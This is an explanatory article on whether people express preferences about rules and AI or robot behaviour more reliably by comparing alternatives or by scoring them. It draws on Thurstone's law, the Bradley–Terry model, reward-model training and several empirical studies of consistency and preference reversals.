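# Comparing or scoring: how people express preferences about rules and constraints

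## What do comparing and scoring mean when the subject is a rule?

Preference elicitation means asking people what they want so that another person, an institution or a machine can act on the answers. People usually either compare alternatives, as a teacher does when ranking essays, or score one thing by itself, as a diner does when giving a restaurant four stars. Psychologists developed methods for both in the 1920s and 1930s, and economists and market researchers later adopted them. More recently, developers of robots and language models (the systems that produce a chatbot's text) have begun to use the answers as training data.

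Much of what people want from such systems can be stated as rules, which are general statements of what a system should do or avoid, such as "stay off the lawn", "keep answers short" or "give no help with weapons". Some rules are constraints, which set a limit beyond which behaviour is either unacceptable or acceptable only with a penalty. A choice between two essays usually shows which one a person thinks is better. It is harder to tell from a choice what they think of a rule, because someone who lets a robot break it may consider the rule unimportant or may only have disliked the alternative more.

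### A robot and an avoid zone

Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) studied this situation in *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, using a simulated factory floor that robots share with pedestrians and vehicles. Users drew traffic rules on a map: one-way roads, speed limits, and zones that the robots should avoid. The software then showed them two routes for the same delivery and asked which they preferred. At least one of the routes might break a rule to save time. For example, a user might mark the area outside a break room "avoid" when the robot could cut through it in 60 seconds or go round it in 90 (these times are invented).

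The user can give relative feedback by comparing two or more alternatives ("I prefer the shortcut to the detour"). They can give absolute feedback by judging one item by itself, with a score ("The shortcut gets 3 out of 7") or a label ("unacceptable"). They can also give descriptive feedback by saying what is good or bad about a behaviour, or why they chose it ("It startled people as they came out of the door").

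In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) formally distinguish absolute from relative feedback. Absolute feedback attaches a number to a single target, while relative feedback attaches a relation (better than, worse than, equal to) to more than one. They concede that the distinction can be unclear, since a person who watches one delivery after another may judge each against the last. They count feedback as relative only if the person explicitly contrasts examples in an immediate shared context. A score of 3 is therefore absolute even if the run looked worse to the user because it came just after a flawless one.

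Rules, principles and constraints count as descriptive feedback in this scheme, because they concern features of behaviour and can cover cases that nobody has yet observed. The avoid zone the user drew was already descriptive feedback. Descriptions can also be comparative. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes "descriptive preferences", which compare features of behaviour, as when a user prefers a quiet robot to a quick one.

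### One crossing, the importance of a rule, and the whole rule

The user can also judge one trip, the importance of the avoid zone, or the complete policy that the robots should follow. At each of these levels, the question can be relative or absolute.

| What the person judges | Relative question | Absolute question |
|---|---|---|
| A single behaviour | Which of these two routes do you prefer? | How acceptable is this route, from 1 to 7? |
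| The importance of a rule | Which matters more, the avoid zone or the speed limit? | How important is the avoid zone, from 0 to 100? |
| A whole rule or set of rules | Should robots always keep out, or only when people are about? | Is "keep out when people are about" an acceptable rule for this building? |

A person's judgment at one level does not necessarily determine their judgments at the others. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people first scored from 0 to 100 how important it was that a language model be factual, safe, creative and so on. These scores are stated priorities, meaning how important a person says a quality or rule is, before or apart from judging examples. The same people then held conversations with several models and scored individual responses from 1 to 100. If someone scores the importance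 of factuality at 90 and later gives a response 40, the two scores don't show whether the person found that response inaccurate or marked it down for another reason.

Chen and colleagues also converted the importance scores into relative priorities by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of that person's scores. This worked for 1,363 of the 1,396 people they analysed. The other 33 had given all seven qualities the same number, so their scores contained no order. If the survey had asked them to choose between qualities, they would have had to put some above others, even if they valued all seven equally.

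*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) treats a whole decision rule as a mapping that assigns an output to every possible case. If the robot makes ten kinds of trip and has two routes for each, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible rules. Ten comparisons, one per kind of trip, are enough to find the best rule, provided that what the user wants on one trip does not depend on what the robot does on the others. This condition can fail, for example when the user wants the noise shared fairly among the people who work along the routes, because no single trip can be fair or unfair in that sense. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable.

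### Weight and threshold

Two numbers can describe how strict a rule is. One is its weight, which is how much the rule counts against other aims. Wilde and colleagues measure weight in units of time. In their model, a route's total is its travel time plus a penalty for each stretch of the avoid zone it uses. The penalty equals the zone's weight, w, and the user prefers the route with the lower total. If the shortcut uses one stretch, its total is 60 + w seconds and the detour's is 90 seconds. Picking the shortcut therefore implies that w is at most 30 seconds, while picking the detour implies that it is at least 30. Another pair of routes, with a saving of 10 or 50 seconds, narrows the range further without the user having to state the weight.

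The procedure starts by setting every penalty equal to the sum of all travel times on the map. No route could save that much time, so each rule starts as an outright ban, and only the user's choices can turn it into a rule that a route may break if doing so saves enough time. Wilde and colleagues expect this to happen with some rules but not others, since safety regulations, for example, may be mandatory.

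A threshold is the point on a scale that separates acceptable from unacceptable. Two users may both treat one crossing as equal to 30 seconds, and so have the same weight, while one of them also finds more than five crossings a day intolerable, however much time they save. The weight does not include that limit. The break-even point of 30 seconds shows only when the shortcut is better than the detour, and both may be unacceptable if the shortcut frightens people and the detour makes the parts arrive too late.

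### Noisy hidden scores

Most methods that turn choices into numbers descend from an idea of the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he started from the fact that people who compare the same two things repeatedly do not always give the same answer. He inferred that the impression an item makes varies around a most common value. A specimen of handwriting looks a little better on one occasion and a little worse on another, and a person prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The better specimen wins nearly always if the two lie far apart on the scale of excellence, but the fluctuations often reverse the order if they lie close together, so the proportion of wins measures the distance between them.

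In modern notation, which *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) sets out, each item has an average score μ and a spread σ, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts a distance into a probability.

Thurstone soon applied the method to broken rules. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 students all 171 pairs of 19 offences and had them underline the more serious offence in each pair. He found that 75.4% thought forgery worse than bootlegging. He used all the proportions to compute a scale on which seduction, then an offence, stood at 2.273 with a spread of 0.438, and forgery at 1.562 with a spread of 0.613. The values differ by 0.711 and the combined spread is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that 83% of the students would call seduction worse, and 82%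 did. The predictions for other pairs were less accurate, and were occasionally off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

The scale had no natural zero. Thurstone set vagrancy at zero because the students judged it the least serious of the 19 offences, and he called the choice arbitrary. He had also told them to underline one offence in each pair even if both seemed equally inoffensive. We therefore can't tell from their answers whether they thought vagrancy was wrong at all.

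The law also bears on how reliable comparisons are. A comparison involves two fluctuating impressions, while a score involves one. If the two fluctuate independently and equally, their difference is about 1.4 times as noisy as either alone. But the full version of the law allows the impressions to be correlated. A reader in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, and whatever raises both equally cancels out of the difference. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference is only as noisy as one impression, and with a perfect correlation the noise disappears. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse than it would alone, exaggerating the gap. The reliability of comparisons therefore depends partly on which effect is stronger, which has to be determined by experiment.

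### The Bradley–Terry model

Current training methods mostly use a close relative of Thurstone's formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If A and B have hidden scores sA and sB, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB))).

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and A wins about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in work on chess, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model uses a logistic curve to turn a score difference into a probability, while Thurstone's uses a normal curve. The two models usually fit data almost equally well.

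The model's simplicity depends on assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of about 2.7 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at about 7.4 to 1. People's preferences may not follow this pattern. Someone might prefer A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its politeness. The model can treat such a cycle only as chance, exactly as probable as the reverse cycle. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, teaching material on training from human feedback, adds that preferences drift, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number.

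The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1, 102 and 101, and −5 and −6 all give 73%, so no number of choices is enough to distinguish these scales. This matters a lot for a rule with a limit, because a limit is a position on the scale and comparisons alone give only distances between scores.

### From judgments to a trained system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it try things and adjust its behaviour to collect more reward. A programmer usually writes the formula for the reward, but few people could write one for "a helpful answer" or "a considerate route". *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the formula with a person who chose between short stretches of an agent's behaviour.

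 The agent's goal was to produce behaviour that the person would prefer, while asking as few questions as possible.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the version that developers use for language models. They start with a model trained on human-written examples to follow instructions. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. When the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, training adjusts its scores. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gave to the person's choice. If the chosen answer scored 1 point higher than the rejected one, the error is about 0.31. If it scored 1 point lower, the error is about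 1.31.

The developers then adjust the language model so that answers with a high reward become more probable. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because otherwise the model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. By this stage the comparisons have been converted into scores, and the language model learns only from those scores.

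Absolute feedback can also train a reward model, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. With yes-or-no labels, the model learns to predict the probability of a "yes". With numerical scores, it learns to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the person's score. If a person scores an answer 4 and the model predicts 2.5, the error is 2.25. The absolute level of the predictions matters here, so adding 100 to every prediction would ruin the fit, whereas under the Bradley–Terry formula it would change nothing.

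### The case for comparing

Researchers often justify collecting comparisons by claiming that people find comparing easier than scoring and answer more consistently. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue that numbers are an unnatural way to express a preference, since nobody says "I like this film 0.4 much", and that a score can change with a person's mood or even the weather. They hold that a comparison such as "I prefer film A to film B" comes more easily and varies less over time.

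*Comparative Separation* (2026) goes further and wrongly credits Thurstone's law with establishing that people are more reliable when they compare than when they score. Thurstone started from the fact that people's comparisons are inconsistent and showed how to build a scale from them. To learn whether scores are less consistent than comparisons, researchers have to collect both for the same items and measure the difference.

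Ease is separate from consistency and depends on how many questions a person must answer. Scoring 19 offences takes 19 answers, while comparing every pair takes 171, although a designer can leave many pairs out. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that a comparison may be wasted on what turn out to be the two worst items. Comparisons become far more effective once the leading candidates are known and only their order is in doubt.

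## Are people more consistent when they compare than when they score?

A person's judgments can be consistent with a known truth, with other people's judgments, or with the judgments the same person would give a week later. Several research teams have measured at least one of these kinds of consistency for both comparisons and scores. They mostly asked people to judge things like distances, paintings and news summaries rather than rules, so the results apply to rules only if people judge a robot's route or a chatbot's answer in much the same way.

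Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 people for each task and randomly assigned them to a comparing or a scoring version. In one task, scorers estimated the distance in miles between pairs of cities, such as San Francisco and Austin, while comparers said which of two pairs was farther apart. The other tasks asked about the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, the pitch of piano notes, the quality of advertising taglines, and the relevance of images to a search.

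To measure both kinds of answer in the same way, the researchers turned each person's scores into comparisons. If someone counted six misspellings in one paragraph and nine in the next, the researchers treated this as a judgment that the second had more. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and image relevance have no true answer, so for these two tasks "error" means the share of answers on which people disagreed with each other.

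In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) published a second table for what appear to be the same experiments, and several of its figures differ from those in the first.

| Task | Comparing error, 2014 | Scoring error, 2014 | Comparing error, 2015 | Scoring error, 2015 | Median time to compare / score, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
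| Ages | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

In the 2014 figures, comparing had the lower error in all seven tasks, and the gap for distances was 29 percentage points. In the 2015 figures, that gap was only 3 points. The clearest remaining advantages for comparing were in the tasks with circles and piano notes, where people perceive two things and say which is bigger or higher. In the two tasks that most resemble stating a preference, scoring had the lower error for taglines, by 2 points, and comparing had the lower error for image relevance, by 4 points.

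People also finished the comparing version sooner in every task. The times are for the whole task, though, and one comparison deals with two items, so they don't show that a single comparison is quicker than a single score. (The 2014 paper gives the same times except for two: 305 seconds to score the distances and 144 seconds to compare the misspellings.)

### Why scores do not contain the comparisons

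A set of scores appears to include every comparison. If someone scores A at 70 and B at 60, we know that they put A higher, and by how much. The data processing inequality, a principle of information theory, says that nothing computed from data can hold more information than the data itself. So comparing could do better than scoring only if people compare two items in some way other than privately scoring each and subtracting.

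Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare in this way. Someone estimating distances might guess, to use invented numbers, 1,100 miles for San Francisco to Austin and 1,200 for Charlotte to Boston, which puts the two in the wrong order. When asked which pair is farther apart, the same person can picture the map and see that one line crosses half the continent and the other runs up the coast, without thinking of a number.

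Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of a generous mood that raises both equally. But it keeps the separate error in each score, and it can't restore a difference that the person rounded away by giving both items the same number. In the seven tasks, every converted comparison came from one person's own scores, so differences between strict and lenient scorers can't explain the remaining gap. Something about producing the numbers must have added error. The same person's scores and choices may even contradict each other.

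### How much noise a comparison can afford

A comparison still carries less information than a score, since it has only two possible answers and a score from 0 to 100 has 101. Shah and colleagues worked out when lower noise in comparisons makes up for this. They assume that a score is the item's true quality plus a random error with spread σc. They also assume that comparisons follow Thurstone's model, in which a person perceives the difference between two items with a random error of spread σ.

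Suppose a researcher has a budget of n answers for d items. Each item then receives n/d scores, and averaging them gives an expected squared error per item of

σc² × d/n.

For comparisons, the error is also proportional to σ² × d/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise and on how far apart the items can lie. Because both errors scale with d/n, doubling the number of answers halves both, and adding items raises both in the same proportion. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and on the range of the items, not on the size of the study.

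Take two answers from a chatbot whose true qualities differ by one point, and a budget of 40 judgments. If single scores have a spread of 1 point, 20 scores for each answer will measure the gap with a typical error of about 0.32 points. Now suppose people make 40 comparisons instead, with a noise of 1 point. By Thurstone's formula the better answer wins 84% of the time. In 40 trials the observed share will typically miss this by about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to an error of 0.24 points in the gap, so comparing is better. If the noise in a comparison is 2 points, the better answer wins only 69% of the time, the error rises to about 0.41 points, and scoring is better. (The calculation assumes that the researcher knows how noisy the comparisons are. It also counts answers rather than reading time, and 40 comparisons mean reading 80 answers.)

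If the gap is instead 3 points and the comparison noise is 1, the better answer will win all 40 comparisons about 95% of the time. The researcher then learns that the gap is large but cannot tell whether it is 3 points or 6, because comparisons show the size of a gap only when people sometimes disagree. The 40 scores still measure the gap to within about 0.32 points.

The theorem is too loose to settle real cases. It places the factor for comparisons between a lower and an upper limit, and when the noise is as large as the largest quality, the 2014 upper limit is more than 500 million times the lower one. Shah and colleagues therefore advise first trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

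They also tested small groups by drawing five people at random from each version of a task, combining their answers, and checking the resulting estimates against the truth, 100 times over. Comparing gave the better order in all three tasks they could use. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the true order and 0 for no relation to it, was 0.547 for comparing and 0.085 for scoring in the distance task, 0.513 and 0.304 with piano notes, and 0.277 and 0.129 with misspellings. Comparing also gave a lower squared error in the values themselves for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and notes (0.444 against 0.508), but scoring did very slightly better for misspellings (0.350 against 0.358). In the 2014 analysis, the researchers first stretched all the estimates to fit a known range, which gave the comparisons a scale that comparisons alone can't provide.

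The tau of 0.085 for distances means that about 46% of all pairs are in the wrong order. This fits the 2014 table's error for scored distances better than the later table's 20%, although both tables count only items that people scored one after the other. It is still unclear how much comparing helps with distances.

### The same experts, the same paintings

Shah's workers each did only one version of a task, so differences between the two groups may partly explain the results. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people score and compare. They recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, and gave each panel 50 paintings. The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the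 1,225 possible pairs in their genre on the same five qualities, choosing the better painting or declaring a tie.

To measure agreement, the researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings. For the comparisons they used Elo, a method from chess that raises an item's rating when it wins and lowers it when it loses, with larger changes for unexpected results. They then computed Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the experts rank the paintings identically and 0 if their rankings have nothing in common. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

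Part of this gap may come from the amount of data. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one score from that expert on each quality, and a ranking based on 24 judgments should be steadier. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that is less open to this objection, in which they turned the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs and looked at one pair at a time. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly and on 28.7% when the choices came from their scores. Some of the difference may still arise because a five-point scale is coarse and produces ties between paintings that an expert could have told apart. The order of the work also favoured comparing, because the experts had studied every painting before they compared any pairs.

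Comparing took the 15 experts far longer than scoring, about 108 hours in total against 7, or roughly seven hours each against half an hour. The ranking from a single expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The scores of three experts correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores, though this figure is helped by the fact that three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does. Even so, three people can finish scoring in about an hour and a half of combined time, so someone with a fixed budget might well prefer three scorers to one comparer.

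Like Thurstone's scale of offences, a ranking built from comparisons has no natural zero, so it can't show whether the best landscape is excellent or merely the best of a weak set. Zhao and colleagues used the experts' scores to fix this. For each genre and quality, they chose as anchors up to six paintings whose scores the experts had closely agreed on, two each at levels 2, 3 and 4. They then calculated the ratings of all the paintings from the comparisons while pulling the anchors towards their agreed levels.

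They calculated the scores with two methods, Elo and a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. Without anchors, the two methods put the paintings in almost exactly the same order, but their final scores differed by an average of 0.282 points on the five-point scale. With anchors, the average difference fell to 0.157. The anchors helped to fix the level of the scores, while the comparisons had already settled the order. But both methods used the same anchors, so their agreement can't show that the experts had placed the few anchor paintings correctly.

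### Different scales

People who agree about the items may still use the numbers differently. One of Zhao's experts gave an average score of 2.30 and another 3.65. The share of extreme scores, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. They differed this much even though each had seen reference paintings for every level and could return to them at any time. Comparing leaves less room for such habits but doesn't remove them. Some experts never declared a tie, while one did so in about a quarter of their comparisons.

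People disagree much more about how to use a scale when it has no upper limit. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein gave 899 jury-eligible people short descriptions of cases in which a company's product or conduct had injured someone. Some participants scored how outrageous the conduct was, and others scored how severely the company deserved to be punished, both from 0 to 6. A third set of participants chose punitive damages in dollars. Groups of people largely agreed about outrageousness and deserved punishment, but their dollar awards for the same case varied greatly.

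Kahneman and his co-authors explain this by the lack of a reference point. Suppose one juror awards $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000 in three cases, and another awards $5 million, $10 million and $20 million. They agree on the order of the cases and the ratios between the awards, and disagree only about how much money expresses moderate outrage. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Sunstein report that 94% of the variation in the dollar awards was noise rather than a difference between cases. When they replaced each person's awards with ranks, the noise fell to 49%.

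In these studies, people agreed when they scored their outrage from 0 to 6. Those scores are absolute feedback, and they worked because both ends of the scale were labeled. So although people sometimes cite the studies as evidence for comparing, they count against open-ended numbers more than against scoring. The weight of a rule is also an open-ended number, and a person who has to state one without any reference point is in much the same position as the jurors who had to choose a dollar amount.

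### Standards that move

One person's scale can also change over time. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) asked online workers whether computer-written summaries were faithful to the original news articles. A week later, 43 of the workers repeated their judgments, 860 in all. The average score moved by 0.92 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Some of this change may be random error rather than a lasting change of standard. The researchers gave no matching figure for comparisons.

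In one robot study, people's scoring standard shifted within minutes. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues had 30 people teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Half gave each attempt one to five stars. After collecting ten scores, the software adjusted the robot's arm movement towards the attempts with the most stars. The other participants watched two attempts and picked the better one, which became the starting point for the next pair.

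Robots that learned from comparisons first got the ball into the cup on the 19th attempt on average, compared with the 36th for robots that learned from stars. They also succeeded in 30% of all attempts, compared with 18%. In interviews, six of the 15 people who gave stars said they had changed their strategy, while none of the 14 comparers who answered the question said so. Several people said they at first gave five stars when the ball came close to the cup, but kept five stars for successes once the robot had succeeded. A near miss could therefore get five stars early on and three later. People who compare can raise their standards in this way without changing their answers, because they would still choose the attempt that came closer.

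The two groups used different learning algorithms, so the researchers checked whether the algorithm explained the result. They replaced the people with cameras that measured the distance between ball and cup, and ran each algorithm 30 times. The comparison algorithm no longer did better. It first succeeded on the 28th attempt on average, and the scoring algorithm on the 24th, which was not a significant difference. Its success rate was also lower, at 19% against 25%. Hindemith and colleagues attribute the earlier result to people giving better feedback when they compared. But the cameras gave the scoring algorithm an exact distance, while people could only give it a rating out of five stars, so some of the earlier difference may come from the coarse scale rather than from inconsistent use of it.

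The participants did not notice any benefit. The two groups gave similar answers about how much they enjoyed the task, how demanding it was, how usable the system was and how well the robot had learned.

### Where scoring does as well

In the news study, the best format depended on how much the summaries differed. Tang and colleagues took 100 articles from each of two datasets, with four summaries of each article by different language models. Some workers scored each summary from 1 to 5. Others used best-worst scaling, a form of relative feedback in which a person picks the best and worst items in a set. The researchers split the workers into two halves and measured how closely the halves' results for the four models correlated, with 100 as a perfect correlation.

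On the first dataset, from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, best-worst scaling reached 87.65, while scoring reached only 45.61. On the second, XSum, scoring was slightly ahead, at 92.77 against 90.31. The CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries contained few factual errors, so many received a 4 or a 5 and the scores hardly separated the models. Workers who had to name a best and a worst summary could not rate them all the same. The XSum summaries had more errors and varied more, so people could see the differences with either method. With only four models, each correlation is based on very few points, but the explanation is plausible.

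Of these tasks, this one is the closest to judging a rule, because "say nothing that the article does not support" is a rule about summaries. The results suggest that scoring is good enough when some summaries plainly break the rule and others keep it, and that comparing helps when all of them come close to keeping it. Extending the scoring scale from 5 points to 10 raised the correlation for scores to 51.36 on the first dataset and 94.85 on the second.

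In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that people scored video clips faster than they compared them. Twenty people trained simulated bodies to run, swim or do a backflip by judging clips one or two seconds long. Each person spent 30 minutes labelling single clips "good" or "bad" and 30 minutes choosing between two clips, in random order. They gave about 14 labels a minute but made 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took about 60% longer. For the running body it took more than twice as long, mainly because the clips in a pair looked alike.

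After the same amount of human time, the bodies trained on labels performed about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, though they said they liked the two methods equally. Each task had only six or seven participants, and results varied a lot between them. White and colleagues also measured what the system learned in half an hour rather than how consistent the answers were, and a less consistent method can still teach the system more if it yields 60% more answers.

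This result and Shah's finding that comparing is quicker seem to conflict because the two teams asked for very different scores. Estimating a distance in miles is slow. Calling a two-second clip good or bad takes hardly longer than watching it, and a comparison requires watching two clips. The advantage of simple labels has limits. When one of the researchers trained the running body with between two and eight categories, three to seven worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that when there are too many categories, it is hard to give each one a meaning and apply it consistently.

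### Strength of preference

White and colleagues also object that a comparison does not show how much better one item is than the other. A user who prefers the robot's detour to its shortcut gives the same answer whether they find the shortcut slightly annoying or appalling.

A high proportion of wins shows that people agree on a preference, but not that the preference is strong. Nearly everyone would choose $10.10 over $10 every time, although nobody cares much about ten cents. Comparisons are usually defended on the grounds that the Bradley–Terry model recovers strength from the proportion of wins, but the model would estimate this trivial preference to be very strong.

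One remedy is to ask people how strong their preference is. Tang and colleagues tried a version of best-worst scaling in which workers also scored the gap between the best and the worst summary on a three-point scale. The correlation between the two halves rose from 87.65 to 92.48 on the first dataset and from 90.31 to 92.98 on the second. This method brings back scoring, but only for the difference between two summaries and on a coarse scale.

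Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, propose a way to learn how strong people's preferences are without asking for scores. In what they call a distinguishability query, a person sees two pairs of behaviours, says which pair is easier to judge, and then picks the better behaviour in that pair only. The method infers that the hidden scores are further apart in the easier pair. Suppose a user prefers route A to B and B to C. Ordinary comparisons can't show whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. If the user finds it easier to choose between B and C than between A and B, then B is probably closer to A. With enough such answers, the method can rank the differences between routes as well as the routes themselves. The person also skips the harder choice, where mistakes are most likely.

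The inference works only if a choice is hard because the two options are close in value. Choosing between $10.10 and $10 is easy even though their values are close, because one option is better in the only respect that differs. A choice can also be hard because a lot is at stake on both sides. A hospital manager may struggle to choose between a robot that sometimes blocks a fire exit and one that sometimes startles patients, but easily choose between two shades of paint for the robot. Someone using this method would conclude that the two shades differ more in value than the two robots do.

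## Why do scores and comparisons of the same answers disagree?

Consistent judgments don't always measure what a researcher wants to know. If everyone on a panel prefers the longer of two answers, they will agree perfectly, but their choices won't show which answer is more accurate. So even where people compare answers more consistently than they score them, their comparisons may not be a better record of what they want. The two formats may bring out different preferences.

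Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen online workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. Both groups had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgment. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each item and, as Shah and colleagues had done, turned the scores into comparisons. They also used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as an AI judge (a language model that compares or scores outputs in place of a person) on 42,000 pairs in both formats.

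| Result of scoring and comparing the same pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer preferred in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the scores, preference in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Preference in the scores, tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% | 8.9% |

### Ties, noise and reversals

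The two groups of people disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. In most of these cases (45% of all pairs), one format produced a tie and the other a preference. This conflict is mild, since a coarse scale can produce ties between answers that people can tell apart side by side. The two formats produced opposite preferences on only 14.2% of all pairs, but that is about a third of the 41.5% on which both produced a clear preference.

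Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between a fourth person's comparisons and the combined verdict of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. If we count agreement between scores and comparisons in the same way, it is 63.1%. By this measure, people who used different formats agreed about as well as people who used the same one. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because a verdict from three people should be steadier than one person's. The formats may therefore still have had some effect, but the headline figure of 60% greatly overstates that effect.

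In a control experiment, Bansal and colleagues showed people two answers together but asked them to score each from 1 to 7. These scores ranked the answers differently from scores given separately in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both sets of judgments used the same scale, so the difference between giving a number and making a choice can't be the cause. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. This experiment has the same weakness, though. They don't report how often two groups disagree when both score the answers separately, so we can't tell how much of the 58% their explanation accounts for.

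They looked for these qualities by asking new groups of workers to explain their judgments of 50 pairs. One pair answered an instruction to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named PersonX and PersonY only once each. One answer was a plain question about which of them was better at peeling oranges, and the other was a little story about the two sharing an orange. Neither contained a blank. The scorers gave the plain question 4, 4 and 5 and the story 2, 1 and 2, and they listed the instructions that the story broke. Two of the three comparers chose the story, and one of them called the plain question "kind of boring in comparison".

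In this case, people enforced the rules when they scored and rewarded liveliness when they compared. This may be because both answers broke the rules, so the comparers looked for something else to separate them. The paper's abstract describes a case with the opposite pattern, in which scorers favoured denser answers and comparers favoured accuracy. With only one example of each pattern, we can't tell from the study which format makes people stricter about rules.

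The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. They had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 11.2 percentage points more often than Alpaca's ordinary answers, and the score-trained model's picks won 5.3 points more often. When people scored answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 points for the score-trained model. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons would therefore see a large advantage for comparison training, but the gap nearly disappears when people score the same systems.

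### Choosing and pricing

When people compare items instead of scoring them, they usually choose one rather than give a number, and they see the items together rather than alone. Psychologists have studied both differences for decades, mostly with gambles and consumer goods.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets like this one:

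- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets have almost the same average value. The safe bet yields 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 per play, and the long shot yields 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. The 173 students first chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

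The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. If they had been careless, the opposite reversal should have been common too, yet 144 students never made it. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because the students had rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, and the ratings were just as high for choices they later reversed.

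Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price on a bet start from the amount they could win and then lower it too little for the poor odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people priced the long shot above the safe bet, but no more people chose it. When the long shot carried the larger loss, more people chose the safe bet, but the prices hardly changed.

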